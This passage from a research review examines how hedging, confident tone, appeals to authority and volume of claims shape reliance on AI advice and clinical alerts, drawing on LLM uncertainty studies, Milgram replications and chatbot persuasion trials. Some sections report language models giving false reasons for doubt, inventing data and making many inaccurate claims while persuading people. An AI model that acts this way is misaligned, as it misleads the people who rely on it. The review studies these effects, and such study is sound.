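The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers it was attached to. In the group that saw it, overall agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, but this change was not significant. The first-person group's advantage came largely from answers without a hedge. When these were wrong, people in that group followed 56.4% of them, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Repeated first-person doubt may have made people more careful with all the system's answers, although the groups may also have differed by chance.

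Hedges placed at random could improve accuracy, probably because a hedge prompts people to check the answer, and checking makes them more likely to get it right. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Even so, accuracy was nearly the same for hedged and plain answers within each group (75.7% and 73.6% with first-person hedges, 70.3% and 69.4% with impersonal ones). People avoided some wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

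Participants without AI were the most accurate, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and they used an internet search for 93% of their own. The researchers excluded 38% of the people who completed the study, mainly to remove careless or automated responses, so the results may describe people who pay more attention than a typical user.

### What models know and what readers infer

A hedge is more useful when the system has good reason for doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o convey their uncertainty to readers. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Across the main experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

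The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

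In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. The longest explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Readers' confidence rose with each step in expressed certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest).

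Readers seem to take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge, so an assistant that follows a hedge with three paragraphs of explanation may undo some of the hedge's effect.

The certainty levels differed in more than their opening words. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave a false reason for doubt, writing that the carts might be moving in different directions even though they were stuck together. Such reasons may explain part of the effect of the "not sure" versions, but the nine-word versions, which gave no reasons, also influenced readers.

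Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when a doubtful explanation accompanied an answer the model had low confidence in. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the estimate excludes anything people might learn from using one.

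People's own answers did not improve when the AI hedged. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave a final answer after reading the AI's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell from the hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

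Accuracy may have risen in the medical experiment and not here because Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and the questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was automatically right. In the kidney patient's case, "I'm not sure" is useful to a doctor who can repeat the blood test or call a specialist. A patient alone at home has fewer ways to act on the doubt.

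### One hundred answers

The figures from the medical experiment can illustrate the effects of different hedging policies. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and readers respond roughly as the impersonal group did. They would follow 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones when the wording is plain, and 83% and 52% when it is hedged.

If the assistant never hedges, readers follow 13.4 wrong answers (20 × 0.67) and reject 4 right ones (80 × 0.05). If it hedges every answer, they follow 10.4 wrong answers (20 × 0.52) and reject 13.6 right ones (80 × 0.17). The table adds three policies that hedge only some answers, with figures rounded to one decimal place.

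| Policy | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge nothing | 13.4 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Hedge everything | 10.4 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| Hedge exactly the 20 wrong answers | 10.4 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Hedge 16 wrong and 8 right answers | 11.0 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Hedge 5 wrong and 9 right answers | 12.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 |

Hedging everything prevents three cases of overreliance and causes almost ten cases of underreliance. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Hedging only the wrong answers prevents the same three cases without causing any underreliance. No assistant can do this perfectly, but one that hedges most of its errors and few of its correct answers still does more good than harm. In the last row, which uses the rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging is so poorly targeted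 that it achieves nothing.

Selective hedging could reduce both errors if it also made plain answers more believable. Once readers learn that an assistant hedges when it is unsure, they can take an unhedged answer as more reliable. Kim and colleagues' results hint at this, even though their hedges were random. People who never saw a hedge followed 88.5% of the right answers, while those who saw some hedges followed 92.2% or 94.8% of the unhedged right answers, depending on the group. The researchers did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. If readers of an assistant that never hedges reject 11.5% of its right answers, they reject 9.2 out of 80. Perfect selective hedging would then cut that number to 4 and the number of wrong answers followed from 13.4 to 10.4.

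The same rates show which answers to hedge. Adding a hedge lowers the chance that readers follow a wrong answer by 15 percentage points, and the chance that they follow a right one by 12. If q is the probability that an answer is wrong, and the two errors are equally bad, a hedge reduces the expected number of errors when

0.15 × q > 0.12 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 44%. If following a wrong answer is four times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%. In the medical experiment, half the AI's answers were wrong, so even random hedges were above the first threshold. An assistant that is right 80% of the time would make its readers slightly less accurate with the same random hedges. The apparent success of hedging in that experiment therefore depended partly on how bad the AI was.

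Hedged answers also take longer to use. In the impersonal group, participants spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the rest. At that rate, hedging all 100 answers would add 39 minutes, while hedging 20 would add about 8. The example also assumes that a hedge has the same effect however often readers see it. If the Japanese results are a guide, readers would come to ignore a hedge that appeared on every answer, so the example overstates the benefit of hedging everything.

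### When the doubt is in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described pieces and an AI system based on GPT-4.1 picked them out and placed them. The person could not see the AI's board and had to judge from its messages whether it had chosen the right piece. In these recordings, the AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

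In the new study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read the exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. One group read the AI's original messages, and another read messages that also precisely described the piece it had placed. Two more groups read the descriptions with hedges added to some of them. In one group, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged the moves for which the model's self-reported uncertainty was highest.

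| Message | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

People who read the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because readers who had asked for one piece could now see that the AI had placed another. Well-placed hedges cut acceptance by another 21 points. Only about half of the wrong moves had a hedge, so hedges must have cut acceptance of those moves by more than 21 points. If people still accepted 57% of the wrong moves without a hedge, they accepted only about 16% of those with one.

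The AI sounded about equally unsure in the two hedged groups, but people made very different decisions. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted far fewer right moves than with the description alone and only slightly fewer wrong ones. The model's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes on these moves, so its hedges were close to random. Poelitz and colleagues asked people what they would do about a recorded move, whereas in a live puzzle, someone who doubts a move could ask a question and get a reply.

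Confident errors cause the opposite problem. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Some had no AI help. Others saw predictions from a system that was right 80% of the time, either alone or with extra information, such as the system's numerical confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar individuals. The researchers chose the system's eight errors so that the confidence or accuracy figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four.

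For a participant of average age who got eight out of ten practice cases right, the published coefficients imply these rates of following wrong predictions:

| What participants saw | Errors with misleadingly high confidence | Errors with suitably low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 85% | 61% |
| Prediction and confidence | 94% | 49% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 91% | 47% |

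Participants who saw the system's confidence figures made 82.5% of their judgements correctly, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its predictions and 78.0% for those with no AI. The benefit came from the correct predictions, where showing confidence doubled the odds that people would follow the system. When the system was wrong, showing confidence made people less likely to follow it if its confidence was low and more likely if it was high. These effects roughly cancelled out over the eight errors.

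The participants in the first row of the table saw no confidence figures, yet they followed 85% of the overconfident errors and only 61% of the others. The cases on which the system was confidently wrong seem to have misled people too. A hedge would have been most useful for these errors, but the system's confidence in them was high, so there was no basis for adding one. There were only four errors of each type, so the pattern may depend on the particular cases. The system expressed its confidence in numbers, and participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right, so verbal hedges without feedback might have weaker effects.

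Other ways of expressing doubt have had mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI system more often, while marking it for the answer as a whole lowered their confidence in their own final answers. People may take word-by-word marking as a sign that the system has examined its answer carefully and that everything left unmarked is safe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that implied a conclusion without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

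An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can also ask instead of hedging. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people making everyday choices, such as which flat to rent. When the assistant asked two questions before answering, people were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement, such as a budget. People were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. The questions made them feel understood, and they seem to have taken this as a sign that the answer was right.

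Hedges may be lost when AI systems pass a text from one to another. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined this process and found that cautious language about artificial sweeteners became more assertive along the way. Readers rated the final version as more credible than the original, but their intentions to act did not rise correspondingly. If one system writes that a kidney result is "probably accurate" and another summarises it for the doctor, the summary may leave out "probably".

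## Appeals to authority, rules and safety

An adviser can also give people a reason to comply. After "Halve the dose", the kidney alert could add any of these sentences:

- "The hospital's kidney specialists advise this."
- "Hospital policy requires this."
- "At the current dose, the drug can build up and cause harm."

The first sentence appeals to the standing of experts, the second to a rule and the third to danger. The first two are appeals to authority, and a doctor can act on either without knowing what the drug does. The third makes a claim about the patient, which the doctor can check against what she knows.

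Each can be a good reason to halve the dose. Kidney specialists know more than most doctors about how the body clears drugs, so their advice is evidence that the lower dose is right. A policy may be evidence too, if its authors studied the question.

The effect of an appeal is easy to confuse with the effect of forceful wording. A sentence can invoke authority gently, as in "The specialists would probably halve it", or forcefully, as in "The specialists insist". Some of the best-known experiments on authority varied the appeal and its forcefulness at once.

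### Milgram's four prods

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers in the United States that they were helping with research on memory. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was working with the experimenter, and the shocks were fake. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods, which he used in this order:

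1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

More than half of the volunteers continued to 450 volts. Textbooks usually present this as evidence that people obey orders, but *Obedience without orders* describes a wave of criticism of that interpretation. One objection is that only the fourth prod is clearly an order.

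The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but stopped it at 150 volts, the level at which the learner first calls out in distress. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) then examined how participants had responded to each prod. They continued 64% of the time after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and never after the fourth.

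Milgram's own recordings contain similar reactions to the fourth prod. One man replied, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

The fixed order of the prods makes it hard to tell whether these percentages show that people resist orders. Only people who had already refused three times heard the fourth prod. Suppose 100 people hesitate and the wording makes no difference. Sixty of them continue 90% of the time after any prod, while the other 40 are more stubborn and continue 10% of the time. The first prod would work on 58 of the 100 (54 + 4). Of the 42 who still refused, 36 would be from the stubborn group, so the second prod would work on only 9, or 21%. The third would work on 11% of those left and the fourth on 10%, so success rates would fall steeply even though the wording had no effect.

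### One prod for each person

In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one of the four prods. They asked 100 volunteers in Britain to choose a negative word, such as "cruel" or "lazy", to describe each of 30 groups of people shown in photographs. The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan. Later ones showed soldiers, fast-food workers and nurses, and the last showed a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. After every photograph, participants saw their prod again, above buttons to continue or stop.

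A separate group of 25 people judged what kind of statement each prod was. Most called the first a request (88%) and the fourth an order (76%). They agreed less about the second, but the largest share (44%) called it a reference to the needs of science.

The table shows Burger's results beside those of Haslam and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their published averages, shows how far people got if they did not finish.

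| Prod | Burger: continued after it | Haslam: average last picture | Haslam: reached picture 30 | Haslam: average last picture of those who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 64% | 21.7 | 24% | 19 |
| "The experiment requires…" | 46% | 26.9 | 64% | 21 |
| "It is absolutely essential…" | 10% | 23.0 | 56% | 14 |
| "You have no other choice…" | 0% | 19.5 | 44% | 11 |

People went furthest when they read that the experiment required them to continue. They lasted 7.4 pictures longer than people who read the order (p = 0.004), a difference that would remain significant after correcting for the six possible comparisons between prods.

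Whether the order worked worst depends on the measure. It had the earliest average stopping point, but 11 of the 25 people who received it reached the last picture, compared with 6 of the 25 who read "Please continue". That difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not suggest the order was less effective than the request. The last column shows how the order could produce both more finishers and an earlier average. People who quit after "Please continue" typically lasted until they had to insult fast-food workers, while those who quit after the order left when the pictures still showed soldiers and gangs. The order may have driven some people away before the task became very unpleasant.

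The order was also plainly false, since "You have no other choice" appeared directly above a button marked "Click to Stop". Some participants may have objected to the falsehood more than to the command. A doctor could react the same way to an alert that she "must" halve the dose, shown above a button that lets her dismiss it.

The judges rated "The experiment requires that you continue" as more like an order than "Please continue" (4.1 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet the first sentence kept people going for longer. Reactance theory predicts that a more forceful message will meet more resistance. But the more forceful sentence also gave a reason to continue, unlike "Please continue", and the reason may have mattered more than the tone.

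### Shared purpose or simple pressure

Haslam and colleagues attribute their results to what they call engaged followership, in which people continue with an unpleasant task because they believe in its purpose and see the person in charge as serving it. A bare order does not appeal to that purpose, and it can make the experimenter seem like an opponent.

Participants' ratings at the end fit this account fairly well. On average, they identified much more with the goals of psychological science (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than with the researchers running the study (3.0). However, only 68 people completed these questions, and completion rates ranged from 52% after the order to 88% after the appeal to the experiment's needs.

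The experiment also can't separate the effect of appealing to science from the effect of giving any reason at all. Across the four prods, how often judges classified a prod as a reference to science correlated perfectly with how often they classified it as a justification. "The experiment requires that you continue" might have worked because people cared about science, because it gave a reason of some kind, or because it sounded like a rule.

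Evidence for engaged followership from Milgram's original experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2014 meta-analysis by a different Haslam, with Loughnan and Perry. It found that, of the changes Milgram made to his procedure, changing how legitimate the science seemed had the largest effect on obedience. But according to The Psychologist, Hollander and Turowetz found little support for engaged followership in interviews that participants gave immediately after the experiment.

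Recordings of the sessions raise further doubts. In *Please continue*, Kaposi studied 140 of them and found that the experimenter said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other three prods combined, and that participants almost always obeyed. The experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire them, and they tended to leave when he offered arguments. A later study by Kaposi and Sumeghy, described in PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026), found that obedient participants often broke the rules of the memory test, which people who cared about the science would presumably have tried to follow.

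"Please continue" worked well in Milgram's laboratory but badly online, and two differences may help explain why. It came first in Milgram's script, so the experimenter used it on everyone who hesitated, including people who needed little persuasion. Milgram's participants also heard the experimenter say it, whereas online participants only read it. In one laboratory recording, a woman who had just given a 405-volt shock heard no response from the learner and asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she went on to 420 volts. Kaposi argues that the phrase was not really polite, because the experimenter used it to dismiss her concern.

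Milgram's experimenter thus got his authority mostly from his laboratory, his coat and his presence in the room. Prescribing software has none of these, so two polite words in an alert can't be expected to have the same effect. The alert's authority has to come from its wording or from elsewhere, such as the reader's trust in the hospital that installed the software.

Responsibility may also matter. Burger's participants were less likely to continue past 150 volts if they had said they felt responsible for what they were doing. The experimenter told anyone who asked that he himself was responsible for any harm. Similarly, if a recommendation refers to hospital policy, a doctor might think the hospital would take the blame and check the advice less carefully. This is speculative, because Burger's finding is a correlation and his participants were not professionals doing their own jobs.

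### Empty reasons

A famous experiment suggests that the quality of a reason sometimes does not affect whether people agree to a request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason. They told others it was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. They told a third group that they were in a rush. The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if they had more.

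| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference.

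The result for small favours is weaker than its fame suggests. Nine of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed after an empty reason, and an exact test gives p = 0.08. Folkes (1985) also challenged the conclusion in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, a partial replication. People were less willing to help when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, which means they were listening to the reason.

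For the kidney alert, an empty reason might be "Halve the dose because it needs to be lower." A busy doctor who sees little at stake might accept it. But changing a prescription is closer to the large favour, where only the real reason seemed to help. "Because hospital policy requires it" falls between the two. The doctor learns from it that somebody has made a decision, but not why the decision suits this patient. The library experiment involved no binding rule, so trials of regulatory wording in hospital alerts are better evidence about that kind of appeal.

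### Vague and concrete dangers

In *Reading This May Harm Your Computer*, Modic and Anderson (2014) compared rewritten versions of a browser's standard warning about websites with malware. The versions appealed to authority, used social influence, or described the threat in vague or concrete terms. A vague warning might mention possible harm to the computer, while a concrete one would describe what the malware was trying to do, such as steal bank details.

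The concrete threat discouraged people most. The appeal to authority also had some effect, mainly among people who trusted the company behind the browser. This suggests that the effect of such an appeal depends on what readers already think of the authority. For example, an alert that cites "the hospital's kidney specialists" might persuade a new doctor who admires them but not a colleague who thinks they are too cautious.

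The study measured what people said they would do, and people may be more careful when answering a questionnaire than when they want to see a website. The concrete warning also contained more information than the vague one, so its advantage is not purely due to phrasing. Someone who learns that a site steals bank details has a better reason to avoid it than someone who learns only that it may be harmful.

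The same is true of the kidney alert. If it reads "The drug can build up and cause harm", the doctor has to remember what kind of harm. If seizures are a real risk of that drug, "The drug can build up and cause seizures" would be clearer. But a vivid danger can mislead her if she doesn't know how likely it is. A drug "can" cause seizures whether it does so in one patient in 10 or one in 10,000, and a risk of one in 10,000 may be smaller than the risk of undertreating the disease. A frightening description could also make a wrong alert harder to reject.

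### Robots and chatbots that act as authorities

People may not grant a machine the authority they would grant a person. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested this in *Persuasive Robots Should Avoid Authority*. A humanoid robot tried to persuade 32 people to change their answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. The robot presented itself as either a peer or an authority figure, and it controlled either financial rewards or financial penalties.

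The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may have considered the robot's authority illegitimate, found its behaviour domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. The sample was small, but the experiment measured whether people actually changed their answers, which most research on reactance does not. Because the experiment varied the robot's role as well as its words, it does not show how people would respond to an alert that sounds authoritative but has no power over them.

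A chatbot can sound authoritative without claiming to be an authority. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger et al., 2024) tested an authoritative style and a disclaimer about the chatbot's limitations with 594 people and a mock-up chatbot. The authoritative style increased trust, but warning people in advance that the chatbot might be wrong had no detectable effect on it. People who trusted the chatbot more also finished with more favourable attitudes towards the subject of the conversation.

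If these results generalize, a confident style can outweigh a written warning, and companies that rely on disclaimers should worry about how their assistants sound. But the evidence that trust led to persuasion is correlational, and people who already liked the subject may have trusted the chatbot because it agreed with them.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers created eight personalities by making the chatbot authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional. Authoritative chatbots made statements instead of asking questions and used "we" more than "I", while submissive ones used hesitant, apologetic language. After the chat, participants decided how much of a virtual €10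 to donate.

Authority had no detectable effect on donations or trust. With 180 people in each half of the comparison and an estimated effect close to zero, the true effect on donations is unlikely to be larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. People rated submissive versions of the chatbot slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, but this was the only sign that authority changed how they saw it, and the result was borderline (p = 0.05).

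Many people may not have noticed the difference. In a separate check with 193 participants, about 77% of those who met an authoritative chatbot recognised its style, but only about 43% of those who met a submissive one did. When the submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter did. Optimism seems to have made it sound confident. In an analysis of the chatbots' language, the authoritative and submissive versions differed reliably only in how often they used words such as "I" and "me". The study therefore shows only that instructing a chatbot to sound authoritative had little effect. A stronger difference in style might have had more.

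The other personality traits had clearer effects. People trusted pessimistic chatbots less than optimistic ones and considered them less competent, but tended to give them slightly more money (p = 0.05). A chatbot that loses trust therefore does not necessarily raise less money, even though each extra point of trust went with an extra €0.97 in donations across all participants.

### Sounding sure and citing an authority

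In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) studied an authoritative tone in three kinds of task, with 845 people in total. Participants rated how much they wanted to see fictional films, how far they agreed with one side of a public debate, or how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. They did each task three times: without any AI text, then with a neutral AI explanation, and then with an explanation in another tone. A comparison group saw the neutral tone again instead.

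On average, the authoritative tone never differed significantly from the neutral one. In the debates, only the humorous tone stood out. The authoritative tone may have shifted women's predictions about defendants more than men's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.067).

The design made an effect hard to find. By the time participants saw the authoritative version, they had already answered the same questions twice and read the same content once, so they had little reason to change their minds. Each comparison involved between 39 and 73 people per tone, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Some of the texts also changed very little between tones. In one explanation about a defendant, the neutral version said he had a low risk of reoffending and the authoritative version said he presented "a low recidivism risk".

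Other texts changed the strength of the factual claim as well as the tone. The neutral argument for cancelling student debt said that cancellation "can reduce" graduates' financial stress, while the authoritative argument said it "will decisively reduce" that stress. An authoritative style often removes hedges in this way.

Participants' comments suggest that people may have reacted in opposite ways, which the average doesn't show. One person thought the authoritative explanation of a debate seemed knowledgeable and felt more confident after reading it, while another found it arrogant. Among those who judged defendants, one called the tone "persuasive and logical" and another thought the extreme language made it less accurate.

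An assistant can also cite an authority without changing its tone. Okoso and colleagues describe research by Gedikli and colleagues in which film recommendations that mentioned authorities or other viewers' approval increased people's interest in films they had not found appealing. Mentioning a respected critic gives some evidence that the film is good, whereas a confident tone gives none unless the system sounds confident only when it is likely to be right.

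### When a chatbot contradicts the experts

Appeals to expertise may become less persuasive when a chatbot argues against them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people an imaginary problem about a flood barrier. A panel of experts had found risks in the project and recommended setting money aside to cover them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, which objected to the experts' assessment, and decided again.

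The chatbot did not claim any authority of its own. The researchers told it not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but each answer ended by encouraging the participant to look at the budget again. Its arguments were opinions the researchers had written in advance, with no checkable factual claims. Even so, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

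The researchers also varied the chatbot's style. Some versions were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments through the participant's work or hobbies. The plain, neutral version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and tailoring each made the chatbot less persuasive when used alone, but not when combined. None of these styles detectably affected how many people changed their decision.

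The experiment shows that a few plausible arguments in plain language can overcome an explicit appeal to expertise. It does not prove that people trust chatbots more than experts. Participants read the experts' view once and then had a conversation that consisted of objections to it, so the chatbot's arguments came last and took up more time. All four groups talked to a chatbot, and none read the same objections from a person before reconsidering the budget. The problem was also fictional, so a wrong decision would not cause a real flood.

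A doctor persuaded by the kidney alert's "The specialists advise halving the dose" may therefore change their mind after a different assistant lists reasons to leave the dose alone. If the alert also explains that the drug builds up at this level of kidney function, the doctor can weigh that against those reasons.

### Information as a sign of expertise

The largest study of persuasion by AI found that content mattered more than rhetorical technique. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight approaches, chosen at random, including telling stories, appealing to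 the listener's moral values, and giving as many facts and as much evidence as possible. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

The instruction to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group. The basic instruction moved them by 8.3 points, and appeals to moral values moved them less than that.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Approaches that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general release.

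The researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims, so the study does not show that style is harmless or that an authoritative chatbot is persuasive only if it has more to say. A model instructed to provide more facts may also sound more certain, write longer answers and use more technical terms, any of which could help make it persuasive.

The number of claims does not seem to fully explain how persuasive the replies in the study were. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The chosen replies must have differed in other ways, such as the relevance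 of their arguments or the confidence of their tone.

Giving many facts quickly can also act as an appeal to authority. Someone who hears 25 facts in nine minutes cannot check most of them, but may reasonably infer that the speaker knows the subject. In the charity experiment, the "rational" chatbots used many more numbers than the emotional ones, and people rated them 0.36 points more competent. The researchers had told all the chatbots to make up realistic data and stories, so the numbers were not evidence of competence. Long explanations had a similar effect on readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

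The most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. This suggests that people may not have been responding only to the substance of what they learned, since false claims should make a message less persuasive once someone notices them. When instructed to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims when the model was instructed to provide information, compared with about two otherwise.

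The falsehoods themselves probably did not persuade people. Telling one model to use invented information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not significantly change how persuasive it was. More likely, people could not tell which claims were false and responded to the overall impression of knowledge. Participants also felt they had learned more from the more persuasive conversations, but they may not have been better informed.

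An assertive tone could make an AI's mistakes harder to notice. Genç and colleagues cite two studies in which assertive language from a language model affected how many factual errors people thought it had made. If confident wording does hide errors, people could follow more bad advice even if the total amount of advice they follow stays about the same.

To separate the two influences, an experimenter would have to give some readers many claims and others few, present each set in both an authoritative and a plain style, and make some of the claims false. If an authoritative style increased belief in true and false claims equally, readers would be treating it as a substitute for evidence. An equivalent test of the kidney alert would compare a version giving one relevant fact with a version listing ten, and record how often doctors halved the dose when the blood test was wrong.

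## Alert wording tested in working hospitals

A doctor would see the kidney alert in an electronic health record, among many other messages, while busy with a patient. Researchers can test wording in that setting by randomly assigning patients or practices to different versions of an alert and counting what clinicians do next. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues did this with two alerts at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York (*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, 2021). Rewording made no significant difference to how clinicians responded to either alert, although one of the experiments was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

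### From a rule to a click

An alert starts as a rule in the record system, such as "kidney function is low and the dose is high". The software checks the rule when a clinician uses the record, for example by opening a patient's chart, ordering a drug or saving a form. If the conditions are met, the alert "fires", meaning it appears on the screen. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, distinguish interruptive alerts, which require a response, from passive alerts, which don't.

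Alerts also differ in how hard they are to get past. Penn Medicine, the health system of the University of Pennsylvania, describes three levels. A soft stop only displays a warning, and a hard stop blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" lets the order through only if the clinician confirms that the patient needs it, a step the designers deliberately make inconvenient.

Hospitals and researchers define acceptance differently from one alert to another. Nurses accepted NYU's flu alert by ordering the vaccine. Doctors could accept NYU's tobacco alert by documenting counselling, prescribing treatment or referring the patient to a telephone quit line. In one trial of printed prompts, doctors only had to tick a box, even if it was to record that they had taken no action.

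Override rates also depend on how often an alert fires. Nurses at NYU originally accepted 2% of flu alerts, but the alert fired about 23 times per patient per day and kept firing until someone ordered the vaccine or the patient stopped being eligible. If a nurse dismissed it for two days and then ordered the vaccine, it would have fired about 46 times for one acceptance, an override rate of 98% even though the patient got the vaccine.

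Alerts can improve care even though clinicians override most of them. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 found better prescribing. Improvement was less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56), and most of the studies had weak methods. The review examined whether alerts help, not how to word them.

### Why alert fatigue sets in

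Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many of these overrides are justified, but clinicians sometimes miss a warning that matters. The usual explanation is alert fatigue. Researchers have understood this as overload, where clinicians get too many messages to pick out the useful ones, or as desensitisation, where they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen before.

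Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. They also received almost 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

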